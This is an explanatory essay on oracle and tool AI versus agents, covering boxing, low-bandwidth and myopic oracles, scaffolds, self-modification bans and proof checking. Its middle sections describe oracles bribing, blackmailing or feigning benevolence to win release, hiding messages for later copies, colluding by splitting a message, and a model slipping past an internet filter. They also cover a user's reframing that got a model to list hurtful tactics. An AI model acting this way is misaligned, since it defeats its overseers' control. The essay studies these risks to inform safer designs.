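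Much of the design is also unfinished. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because the software would have to separate measurements from mere claims across an enormous body of text. If it recorded a false claim as fact, the Predictor would learn it as true.

Nobody has tested the argument on a trained system. The paper reports no experiments, and when LawZero (2026) announced it in July, experiments to check its assumptions had only been proposed. Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining an existing language model on contextualised data could give some early evidence. But the real Predictor would not start from an existing model, because the safety argument assumes that the Predictor learns only from contextualised data. In September, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project, LawZero (2026)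 still described Scientist AI as under development.

### Predicting what a dangerous agent would write

A predictor with no goals of its own can still produce text that serves another agent's goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines this problem. Suppose a user asks a text predictor for a scientific paper from 2040 that solves a problem no person has come close to solving. The predictor estimates a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous AI will be writing scientific papers by then. It also estimates that such an AI would have a 50 per cent chance of producing the solution, while people without it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Given that the paper exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is 96 per cent.

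An accurate predictor would then write the paper that this AI would write, including any flaw the AI would have added for its own purposes. The user would be reading the work of a persuasive AI that does not exist yet. If people were just as likely to solve the problem, the probability that the author was dangerous would be only 5 per cent. So the danger is greatest when users ask for work far beyond what people can do, which is what they would most want from a powerful system.

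Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking for work that people could plausibly have done themselves, and specifying circumstances in which a dangerous AI is unlikely to be the author. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 proposal for a predictor with no concept of itself, had already recommended something similar. To find a cure for cancer, users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. Once a first success had made the oracle famous, however, it might predict that the oracle would find the next cure too. If it wrongly modelled the oracle as manipulative, it would predict a manipulative answer. The proposal describes this as very unlikely, but recommends asking for a cure discovered by a group with no access to AI oracles.

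One commenter agreed that a predictor without a concept of itself would probably be safe from this kind of agency, but doubted that anyone knew how to build one. A system often predicts the world better if its model of the world includes itself and its effects. The commenter also saw no way to tell in advance whether training would produce a system with such a model.

Specifying safer circumstances can also fail. If a user types that the year is 2040 and nobody has developed advanced AI, an ordinary language model may treat the text as fiction and continue with more fiction. Scientist AI separates facts from claims, which should help because users could enter the absence of AI as a fact rather than as something somebody wrote.

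The Predictor in Scientist AI also returns probabilities rather than papers, so users would normally ask whether a given cure works, not what a future paper about it would say. But Bengio and colleagues note that its probabilities could in principle be used to predict the next word, as a language model does. Anyone who generated a paper from 2040 this way would face the same problem with its author. Bengio and colleagues respond that a Predictor which attributes a text to a malicious agent should also predict that the text will do harm, and the guardrail would then withhold it. This defence depends on the Predictor detecting the harm in a text whose supposed author is far more capable than any person.

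## Self-modification and the conversion of tools into agents

What people learn by testing a system or searching it for hidden goals applies to the version they examined. If the system later rewrites part of itself, its users are running a program that nobody has tested. A ban on self-modification removes this danger because the system then changes only when people replace it, and they can review each new version before anyone relies on it.

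The chance that a self-modification introduces a serious fault matters most if the system changes often. Suppose the system changes its own code 50 times in a month, and each change has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault is about 40 per cent. If people tested every change first and caught nine faults in ten, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

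A ban on self-modification does not protect against a bad criterion, a misleading display or a malicious user. It also does not cover changes in behaviour that leave the code unchanged. For example, a language model with fixed weights may keep notes and read them before each task, and after a month it may behave quite differently from the model people tested.

It is less clear how much a ban on self-modification would weaken the system. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself.

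### The Rubik's Cube argument

Yudkowsky's most concrete argument used the Rubik's Cube. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and nobody has a perfect way to judge how many moves apart two of them are. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions just by looking at a cube and thinking.

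Running the human method of prediction on better hardware, as Karnofsky had suggested, would not be enough. A human mind running a thousand times faster would still be poor at the cube if it relied on intuition, and would have to do what the researchers did to match them. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to outdo humanity on such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

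However, writing code is different from rewriting oneself. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the researchers' brains worked the same way after they wrote their programs. A ban on self-modification would therefore allow a planner to write a cube-solving program, run it in a sealed workspace, read off the answer and delete it.

The distinction between self-modification and writing a new program matters less if the planner writes a better planner and passes every later question to it. The original code is unchanged, but the answers now come from a program that nobody has tested. Omohundro expected a system with a goal to evade a ban on self-modification in this way. A system without a goal might do the same if passing questions on produced answers that scored better. A useful ban would therefore have to cover any new program that determines what users see.

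Later work on Rubik's Cube suggests that a strong solver does not need to write code. DeepCubeA, published by Forest Agostinelli and colleagues in 2019, combines a human-written search algorithm with a neural network that estimates how far a position is from being solved. It solved every test cube and found a shortest solution about 60 per cent of the time. Training changed the network's weights, but people wrote the training procedure, and training ended before anyone used the solver.

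### Improvement that stops, or happens elsewhere

Karnofsky did not think a system had to modify itself to become powerful. In the emails published by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he pointed out that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost as soon as engineers worked out how to make them calculate. They ran methods people already understood, only faster and more reliably. He expected prediction to develop similarly.

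Karnofsky also doubted that a machine could easily improve on the human method of prediction, which evolution had refined over millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn replied that a machine might find many easy improvements, because human thought is a recent product of evolution, which worked with poor materials and selected for the survival of genes. Karnofsky accepted that there was a substantial chance that either of them was right.

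*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints part of his 2012 essay, includes his suggestion that engineers could let a system improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, to produce a new tool. He had sketched such a loop for Tallinn. The program modifies its prediction function, works out a plan and checks whether the plan is fast and reliable enough. If so, it displays the plan and stops. Otherwise it starts another round.

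A stopping rule lets people inspect the system at a set point, but gives them little information about what they will find. If each round made the system 10 per cent stronger on some measure, ten rounds would multiply its strength by 2.6 and a hundred rounds by nearly 14,000. The rounds also select for whatever scores best, so, as with training, the highest-scoring system may contain a goal nobody specified. Karnofsky's proposal is therefore safe only if people can test the final tool without relying on what they knew about the first one.

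Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described AI improvement as the work of a development process made up of many separate services, and rejected the idea of a system that improves itself. One service might design training methods, another might write the tests that compare models, and others might search for better network designs or lay out computer chips. None needs to be good at everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, each advance speeds up the others, and progress could become very fast without any one system rewriting itself.

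Self-driving cars show why developers might prefer this arrangement. A car that learned only from its own journeys would learn slowly, whereas a fleet may drive millions of miles a day. The manufacturer can pool the fleet's experience, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. Drexler thought this approach would produce better as well as safer results, which would leave developers little reason to build the whole process into a single agent.

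| Route to a stronger system | What designs the change | Who or what puts it into use | Does a ban on self-modification forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system rewrites itself | The system | The system | Yes |
| Karnofsky's limited rounds | The system | The system during the rounds, then people | Yes, unless people allow an exception |
| Drexler's services | Other AI systems, with some human guidance | A development process, after testing | No |
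| An oracle gives advice | The oracle | People | No |

Drexler's description of AI development broadly matches how it now works. Companies train a model, test it, release it with fixed weights and use it to help build the next one. But he expected specialised services different enough to check one another, and considered this diversity essential. If one general model writes the code, designs the tests and grades the results, a flaw in it can affect both the new system and the test meant to catch the problem. Drexler also acknowledged that combinations of services might behave unexpectedly, and that these services would make it easier to build the agents he considered unnecessary.

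### Improvement through people

An oracle can help replace itself without changing its own code. People could ask it to design a better oracle, build that design, and then ask the new oracle to do the same. Every version complies with the ban on self-modification, but after several rounds the result may differ from the original as much as if the first oracle had rewritten itself.

Tallinn thought developers would find this the easiest way to make their system more powerful. He noted that an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design better machines, requires only that one machine can program another. Karnofsky agreed that developers would ask for improvements, but he expected them to consider each suggestion the way a driver considers a suggested route. Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, saw this process as an advantage, because people whose oracle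 was too weak could use its advice to build a stronger one.

Human review separates this process from self-modification, and it is only as good as the reviewers' understanding. If an oracle proposes 100,000 lines of code and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, one review takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Reading the code may not be enough, since a neural network's behaviour depends heavily on its training data. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI systems already help produce their successors' training data.

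AI companies want their models to do much more of the work of building new models. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI systems can already produce code much faster than people can read it. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated about 500,000 lines of the program Bun into another programming language in under two weeks. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to read that much code.

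AI improvement could also accelerate itself when people make the changes. According to Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year over the last decade, largely through many small changes. AI systems that found such changes faster would make it cheaper to run more AI systems, which could look for further changes.

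Genewein and colleagues point out that self-reinforcing growth usually meets limits long before it gets out of control. They write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun", and that nobody knows at what point bottlenecks will slow it. However far this automation goes, a ban on self-modification would not forbid any of the work described here.

### Turning a tool into an agent

People can also turn a tool into an agent without changing its code. In 2011 Tallinn asked Karnofsky to imagine a simple "master" program connected to an oracle. It repeatedly asks the oracle which data to send over the internet to achieve some aim, and sends whatever the oracle recommends. Tallinn's example of an aim was to remove as much oxygen as possible from the atmosphere. A modern scaffold can work in the same way:

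```
record = empty
repeat until the goal is reached:
    action = tool(goal, record)
    result = carry_out(action)
    record = record + result
```

The tool only suggests what to do next. The scaffold carries out the suggestion, adds the result to a record and queries the tool again. If something blocks the first attempt, the record shows the failure and the tool can suggest a way round it. The combined system therefore chooses actions to achieve a goal, which makes it an agent, even if the tool has no preference about the outcome. The goal is in the text that the scaffold passes to the tool each time.

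Karnofsky thought such a program would probably be as dangerous as Tallinn feared, though he noted that a system that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body. He had also written that connecting Google Maps to a car would not be easy and that no reasonable person would be tempted to do it. Several companies have since spent billions of dollars developing cars that plan their own routes and drive themselves.

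In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a scaffold that called the model in a loop of this kind. The loop was easy to write, but Auto-GPT often got stuck or repeated itself because the model was not good enough at choosing a long series of actions. Developers have since trained models to do this better by rewarding them for completing tasks. Removing the scaffold takes away such a model's means of acting, but leaves any goals or habits that this training produced.

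### Why people might choose agents

One system administrator who joined the debate described the same progression in everyday work. They would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. They had learned from many errors how to do this without causing damage, but they still got surprises.

The writer Gwern expects people to treat powerful AI in the same way. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic argument based on Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person's approval takes a fixed share of the time needed for each decision, improving the machine can never speed up the process by more than this:

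`greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (person's share of the time)`

If the machine takes ten minutes to propose a plan and a person takes ten minutes to approve it, making the machine a hundred times faster reduces the total from 20 minutes to just over ten. Removing the person as well reduces it to six seconds. So the faster the machine gets, the larger the share of the total time its owner saves by removing the person.

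The person may also stop improving the decisions. Gwern describes chess played by teams of people and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they chose among the moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other side had made a mistake.

This argument is strongest where speed matters and people add little to the machine's judgement, as in share trading. Even there, removing people can be expensive. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. In drug development, by contrast, if testing a candidate takes five years, spending a week reviewing the list of candidates adds less than half a per cent to the total time. Drexler similarly argued that there is less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are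 higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more efficiently when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. She can find it to within a degree in ten tests if she chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, halving the remaining range every time. If she has to choose all the temperatures in advance, she needs 999 tests.

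However, many of the choices on Gwern's list are internal to the computation, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on or how long to keep calculating. A tool can make these choices without acting on the world. Experiments do affect the world, but a tool can suggest each one and a person can carry it out. The engineer would need to approve only ten tests, so she would lose some time but no information. In such cases the argument about learning becomes another argument about delay. The argument about learning is stronger when a system needs millions of small experiments, as a robot learning to walk might, because nobody could approve each one.

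Karnofsky was willing to let a tool collect data through a fixed set of safe actions. He also thought engineers could drop particular review steps once experience showed that the system worked as intended. That would recover some of the speed lost to review, but it could also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

Gwern offers a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, and can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and enough time to benefit from exploring. It also compares only performance, so if the score leaves out disasters, an agent that does slightly better at a task but occasionally causes a disaster still counts as better.

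### Keeping a tool from becoming an agent

Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that people could build a safe oracle, and thought that competition from agents would not make it pointless. However safe a design is, somebody will be able to build something more powerful and less safe, so people will eventually have to agree on where to stop. He suggested stopping at oracles, because a rule that an AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple and outside auditors might be able to check it. A rule about how much effect an agent may have on the world would be much harder to define.

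Byrnes also argued that a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into a dangerous agent than to remove the restraints from a safe agent. Tallinn's loop makes this doubtful, and Byrnes thought the barrier was probably not very high. His argument for a simple rule is stronger, since auditors can check what a computer is connected to without understanding the model that runs on it. But commenters replied that keeping a person formally in charge may make little difference. If an operator approves every suggestion, the AI in effect makes the decisions without breaking the rule. In 2022, Byrnes added a note warning that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

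Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design allows people to build an agent around the Predictor, which would check each proposed action for harm. This partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because an automatic check does not have to wait for a person. The check would still slow the system down, to half speed if checking an action took as long as proposing it.

Their design does less to answer the argument about learning. Consequence-invariant training prevents the Predictor from learning by trial and error which actions work, and no experiment has yet measured how much this reduces its ability. The safety guarantees also wouldn't stop somebody with access to the Predictor from ignoring the guardrail and putting the Predictor in a loop like Tallinn's.

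### Where answering ends and acting begins

A company could restrict its own models to answering questions by removing *tool use*, which is the ability to operate software such as a web browser. The term means almost the opposite of tool AI. Without tool use, a model can only produce output for somebody else to use. The same model can therefore answer or act, depending on what its developers connect it to.

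The line between a tool and an agent is easy to draw for a model that only writes text, but harder for one that collects information, because even a web search sends a message to somebody else's computer. Byrnes's rule about pixels would forbid such a search, whereas Karnofsky thought a tool might safely use a service such as Google's to gather data.

Suppose a model in training is not allowed on the internet, but finds a way past the filter and asks an outside chatbot for help with its task. It has behaved like an agent by getting around an obstacle to reach a result, even though it only asked a question, as the user of an oracle does.

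A rule against acting also has to specify which systems it covers. Byrnes wanted to ban only agents with general intelligence and a model of the world, and to allow narrow robots and automated systems, but he was not sure exactly where to draw the line. One commenter expected companies to exploit this uncertainty. In the commenter's view, a company that had gained an advantage from each upgrade would argue that its system would still be narrow after the next one, especially if stopping would help a competitor.

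Another commenter suggested that governments restrict access to computer chips instead. Few places make them, and large computing centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Such limits might keep most people from building a very powerful system, but they would not stop anyone who already had a powerful tool from connecting it to a scaffold.

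## Limiting what the system may answer and work on

People who have a powerful system can limit how they use it, for example by accepting only "yes" or "no" as an answer or by giving it one small job. These limits don't change whether the system has goals. A system with goals would still have them if it could send out only one word a day, and the drug-search program would still have none if it could print a million pages. A limit that holds back a persuasive system with goals may therefore do nothing about the mistakes of an optimiser without them.

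### The precautions of 2012

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed ways to control an oracle. These included isolating the computer except for a simple question-and-answer channel, resetting it after each question, controlling what information it had about the world, and using several oracles to check one another.

Resetting a persuasive genie would stop it from studying one operator for months. It could still hide a message in its answer for a later copy of itself, which would read the message if people included that answer in their next question. A goal-free optimiser would not use what it learns about the operator, and resetting it would not correct a score that leaves out a side effect.

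Withholding information about people from a genie will make it harder for the genie to manipulate them, but withholding it from a drug-search program makes that program more likely to poison them by mistake.

Comparing the answers of several oracles can help with both systems, provided that the oracles do not share an aim or a flaw.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke, citing the survey, mention bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence as ways an oracle might get its operators to release it. It might also give answers that seem harmless but eventually lead to its release.

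### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list people fixed in advance. If the list leaves out every answer that could lead to the oracle's release, even a hostile superintelligence can't give such an answer.

The number of permitted answers determines how much information each reply can carry, measured in bits:

`bits = log₂(number of permitted answers)`

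A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A choice among 1,024 answers carries 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), little more than one typed character, which usually takes 8. But a hundred such replies carry 1,000 bits, enough for a 125-character message that could include a bribe and some instructions. The oracle could also send information through the timing of its replies. If it could reply at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, each reply would carry another 10 bits, so operators would need to release answers on a fixed schedule.

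Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle maximise only the reward for its next answer, because an oracle that maximised its total reward over many questions might split a dangerous message across several harmless answers.

Several oracles could do the same thing together. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle may do best by supplying half of a message that gets them both released. Each of the 32 possible halves may be harmless alone, but people would have to check all 1,024 combinations to know that the whole message was safe.

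Counting bits also doesn't measure how much damage an answer can do. If a list contains 1,024 drug formulas and one is a slow poison, 10 bits are enough to select the poison. Even a "yes" is dangerous if the question is whether to launch a missile. Somebody has to make sure that every allowed answer to a question would be safe to act on.

If people can do that, the list protects them from both a persuasive genie and a goal-free optimiser, because neither can produce a plan that nobody has examined. Quantilisation aims for similar protection by making unusual plans unlikely, whereas the list rules them out. The drawback is that nobody can list a cure that hasn't been discovered. If another AI system draws up the list, the users' safety depends on that system.

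A list is more useful when people know the options but not which is best. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples asks which company's shares will perform best over the next week. The reward for naming a company is:

`R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)`

Here |L| is the number of companies on the list, and r(o) is the chosen company's place in the final ranking. With 101 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.9 for the eleventh and 0 for the worst.

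Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for answers that people have read, so its answers could be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. This rules out asking which of ten banks will fail, because naming a bank could cause it to fail.

They also suggest a way to ask which of several research projects deserves funding. People would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The oracle's reward would remain undecided until the projects ended, but it could influence them only through the choice it had already made.

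### A reward that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let the oracle say much more but try to make sure it gains nothing by getting out. Their design is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that it is concerned only with the near future. It works like this:

1. An operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer and starts an episode. The door locks.
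2. At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
3. BoMAI chooses its texts to get as much reward as possible in the current episode.
4. The operator presses a button to leave. This ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.
5. The operator goes out. No new episode starts until an operator begins one.

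Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to copy it onto every computer in the world. The episode would be over and its rewards fixed by the time he left the room to do so. BoMAI would therefore get more reward by giving him an answer he liked. It is still an agent and may still be very persuasive, but the design removes its incentive to get released.

The computer stores the rewards in its memory, so a very capable BoMAI might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later altered the stored numbers. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits two theories equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator types or the number the memory ends up holding.

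To favour the first theory, Cohen and colleagues penalise theories that need a lot of memory. BoMAI considers many possible models of the world and plans with the one it finds most probable. Each model's starting weight depends on ℓ, the memory it needs for working out what happens during an episode:

`starting weight ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1`

A model in which outside events can change the current rewards must track the outside world during the episode, while a model of the room alone can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens. If β is 0.01 and tracking the outside world takes three extra units of memory, the first model starts with a millionth of the second's weight, all else being equal.

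Cohen and colleagues prove that if the penalty is severe enough (β is small enough), then with probability as close to 1 as they like, BoMAI eventually stops planning with models in which the current rewards depend on its effects outside. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its outputs in some episodes while it is learning. BoMAI consults the mentor less often as there is less left to learn.

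These results depend on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside effects can change the current rewards needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that programs that scored above the median on a public set of test environments used more memory in larger environments.

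Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The theorem also gives no figure for how many episodes must pass before BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends the rewards, well before it has learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

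The design also limits which answers the operator can reward properly. He has to give the reward before he leaves, so he can't try a proposed drug on a patient first. BoMAI therefore does best by giving an answer that convinces him, whether or not it is right.

Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people could discover the fault and try again. In a later episode, operators could become better judges by asking for the best argument against a new proposal. This is reasonable when people can survive the first mistake, but it would not help somebody who left the room with plans for Wentworth's garage power plant. The sealed room also does little to protect against a goal-free optimiser's mistakes.

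### Answers that a program can check

For some questions, a simple program can check the answer instead of the operator. It may take a while to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but a calculator can confirm at once that 83 and 97 do. Much of mathematics can be checked by computer too, if the proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a program to confirm that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

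If a proof passes a checking program, the theorem holds regardless of who wrote the proof or why, so the check works for both a persuasive genie and a goal-free optimiser. People who feared manipulation could have the program output only whether the proof was valid, so that they learned one bit and never saw the genie's text.

The proof checker could have a bug, and a powerful optimiser searching for any proof the checker accepts might find it. Keeping the checker's core small reduces this risk, as does running a second checker written by other people. A more ordinary problem is proving the wrong theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether all numbers of a certain kind have some property, but the formal definition accidentally describes numbers that don't exist. Lean will accept a proof that they all have the property, because there are no exceptions, but the proof won't tell the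 mathematician anything about the numbers they meant. Someone who understands the question still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches.

OpenAI published two sets of AI-generated mathematics in 2026 and checked one much more thoroughly than the other. In August it released a model called Astra's solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten formal proofs contained no "sorry", which marks a skipped step in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company helped to write the formal proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

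The second release, on 6 October, was far larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, or about 156 if each group has one main result.

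The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the error affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more to correct their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

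Lean would normally reject a sign error. Infobae later still reported three withdrawals, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects more errors, possibly including serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean, though he thinks most of the results will turn out to be right or repairable. The independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted before the release had not endorsed the findings.

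Readers also had trouble understanding some of the manuscripts. One mathematician reported that a colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A machine-checked proof would show that the result is true, but people might still not learn why it is true or what else the method could do.

Even in mathematics, where automatic checking works unusually well, most of the main results in the October release were released without it. Most practical questions cannot have a checker like this. It only has to confirm that a proof follows from its axioms, but whether a drug is safe depends on facts about human bodies that nobody has written down as axioms, so people have to test the drug.

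Proofs can only partly establish that software is safe. Engineers can prove that a program for landing aircraft always obeys its specification, but they can't prove that the specification covers every situation a pilot will meet. If the specification leaves something out, a program that obeys it may still crash the plane.

As with the garage power plant, an answer can be correct and still be harmful. If an oracle found a fast way to factor large numbers, anyone could verify the factors, but criminals could use the method to break much of the encryption that now protects communications.

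### Helping only the right people

Many AI systems refuse some dangerous requests, but a user can often disguise the purpose. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give the example of a user who wants to make a coworker unhappy. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help, but when the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch for, it listed hurtful tactics.

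Mattsson and colleagues asked whether an oracle could avoid this by finding advice that helps only people with good intentions. They studied games between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In one game, treasure lies in one of two places, and each player chooses where to look. If only one player chooses the right place, that player gets all the treasure. Otherwise, each gets half. Without advice, each player gets half on average. If an oracle privately tells the defender where the treasure is, her average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both players, they both go to the right place and she gets half.

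Their main theorem concerns players who may not be able to work out their best strategies unaided. In almost all the games considered, somebody who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's with relatively little computation. If the oracle always gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy and cannot tell who is asking, an attacker who is at least as good at computing can ask the same question and work out his own.

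Some restrictions are still useful. Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which revealing only part of what the oracle knows helps the defender without helping the attacker. An oracle that knows who is asking can also avoid the problem by advising only the defender. But the theorem does not assume that the oracle has goals of its own, so removing them would not remove the conflict between helping defenders and denying help to attackers.

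### Narrow components

People can also limit the work they give a system. A company that wants a new drug could divide the work among several components instead of giving the whole project to one powerful AI system. One component would propose molecules, another would predict how strongly each molecule acts on the disease, and a third would look for side effects. A person or an ordinary program would combine the results.

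These components resemble the services in Drexler's account of AI development, each of which has a bounded task, limited in scope and duration. He expected that strongly optimising a component for such a task would make it less capable at everything else, provided that developers also optimised it to use little computing power. An efficient translation system, for example, would have no spare capacity for planning routes.

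Developers can also restrict the information a component has. It can't use or pass on information that was missing from both its training and its inputs, except what it can infer, and inference has limits. Drexler's example was that nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Such restrictions work even when developers do not understand the component's internal calculations. Developers can monitor which components a larger system uses, too. If a system for organising food production started using one that designs nerve poisons, this could trigger a warning.

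Restricting knowledge helps against a persuasive genie, because it needs to understand people to manipulate them. A bounded task can also make a goal-free optimiser's mistakes easier to find, because people can test each component separately. But a component with a narrow task can miss problems outside that task. The component that predicts a molecule's effect on the disease will not detect that the molecule damages the liver, so the company relies on another component to check for this and on whoever combines the results to take the warning seriously.

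Companies now often give narrow jobs to general language models. A model used only to translate recipes may also know a great deal about chemistry and psychology. Drexler thought that broad knowledge was compatible with safe work on a bounded task, and that it could improve translation. That may be true, but a general model keeps its broad knowledge in a narrow job, so the protection that comes from missing information is gone.

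Combining narrow components could also produce an agent, though Drexler thought people were too quick to assume this would happen. Components can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and a user can consult one without the others. A component that always gives the same output for the same input cannot negotiate with other components or adapt to their plans. The two 5-bit oracles described earlier would collude because both benefit from release and each can predict the other's actions, but components with no interest in release would not have that reason to cooperate.

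But the components together can act as an agent without colluding. Suppose an online shop has one component that writes advertisements, another that sets prices and a third that orders stock. A simple program tries small changes to all three and keeps those that raise profits. If the government bans one misleading sales tactic, the program will tend to keep changes that get round the ban. As with Tallinn's loop, the combined system is an agent, although no component has profit as its goal.

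Drexler accepted that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". Much depends on how the results are combined. If a shop owner reviews proposed changes herself, for example, she can reject a profitable one that cheats her customers.

### Testing every program for harm

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can examine every AI system and correctly report whether it would ever do harm. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

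Take any program T and input I. Suppose T runs in isolation, so that it does no harm itself. Now write a new program with two steps:

```
run T on I
harm people
```

The new program reaches its second step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore be used to tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, proves that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe. This is a weaker conclusion than the title suggests, because people can still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if they designed it with a proof in mind. For example, it is easy to see that a program will stop if all it does is print one of ten approved answers.

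A safety test may also reject programs whose safety it can't determine. The programming language Lean has a similar rule, normally accepting a function only if Lean can establish that it always finishes or the programmer proves that it does. Lean therefore rejects some functions that would have finished, and programmers rewrite them or supply the missing proof. A laboratory could similarly refuse to run any AI system that lacked a proof of safety, though this would rule out some safe systems.

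Time limits also help, because operators who always switch a program off after an hour need to know only what it can do in that hour. They could run T alone for an hour to find out whether it stops in time.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about BoMAI shows that a safety proof is possible for one design, though the proof depends on the assumptions above and nobody can run the design. For systems that people can run, the lack of a complete formal definition of harm is a more immediate obstacle than Turing's result. Alfonseca and colleagues could leave `harm people` undefined in their program, but anyone who wants to prove a real system harmless must define it exactly.
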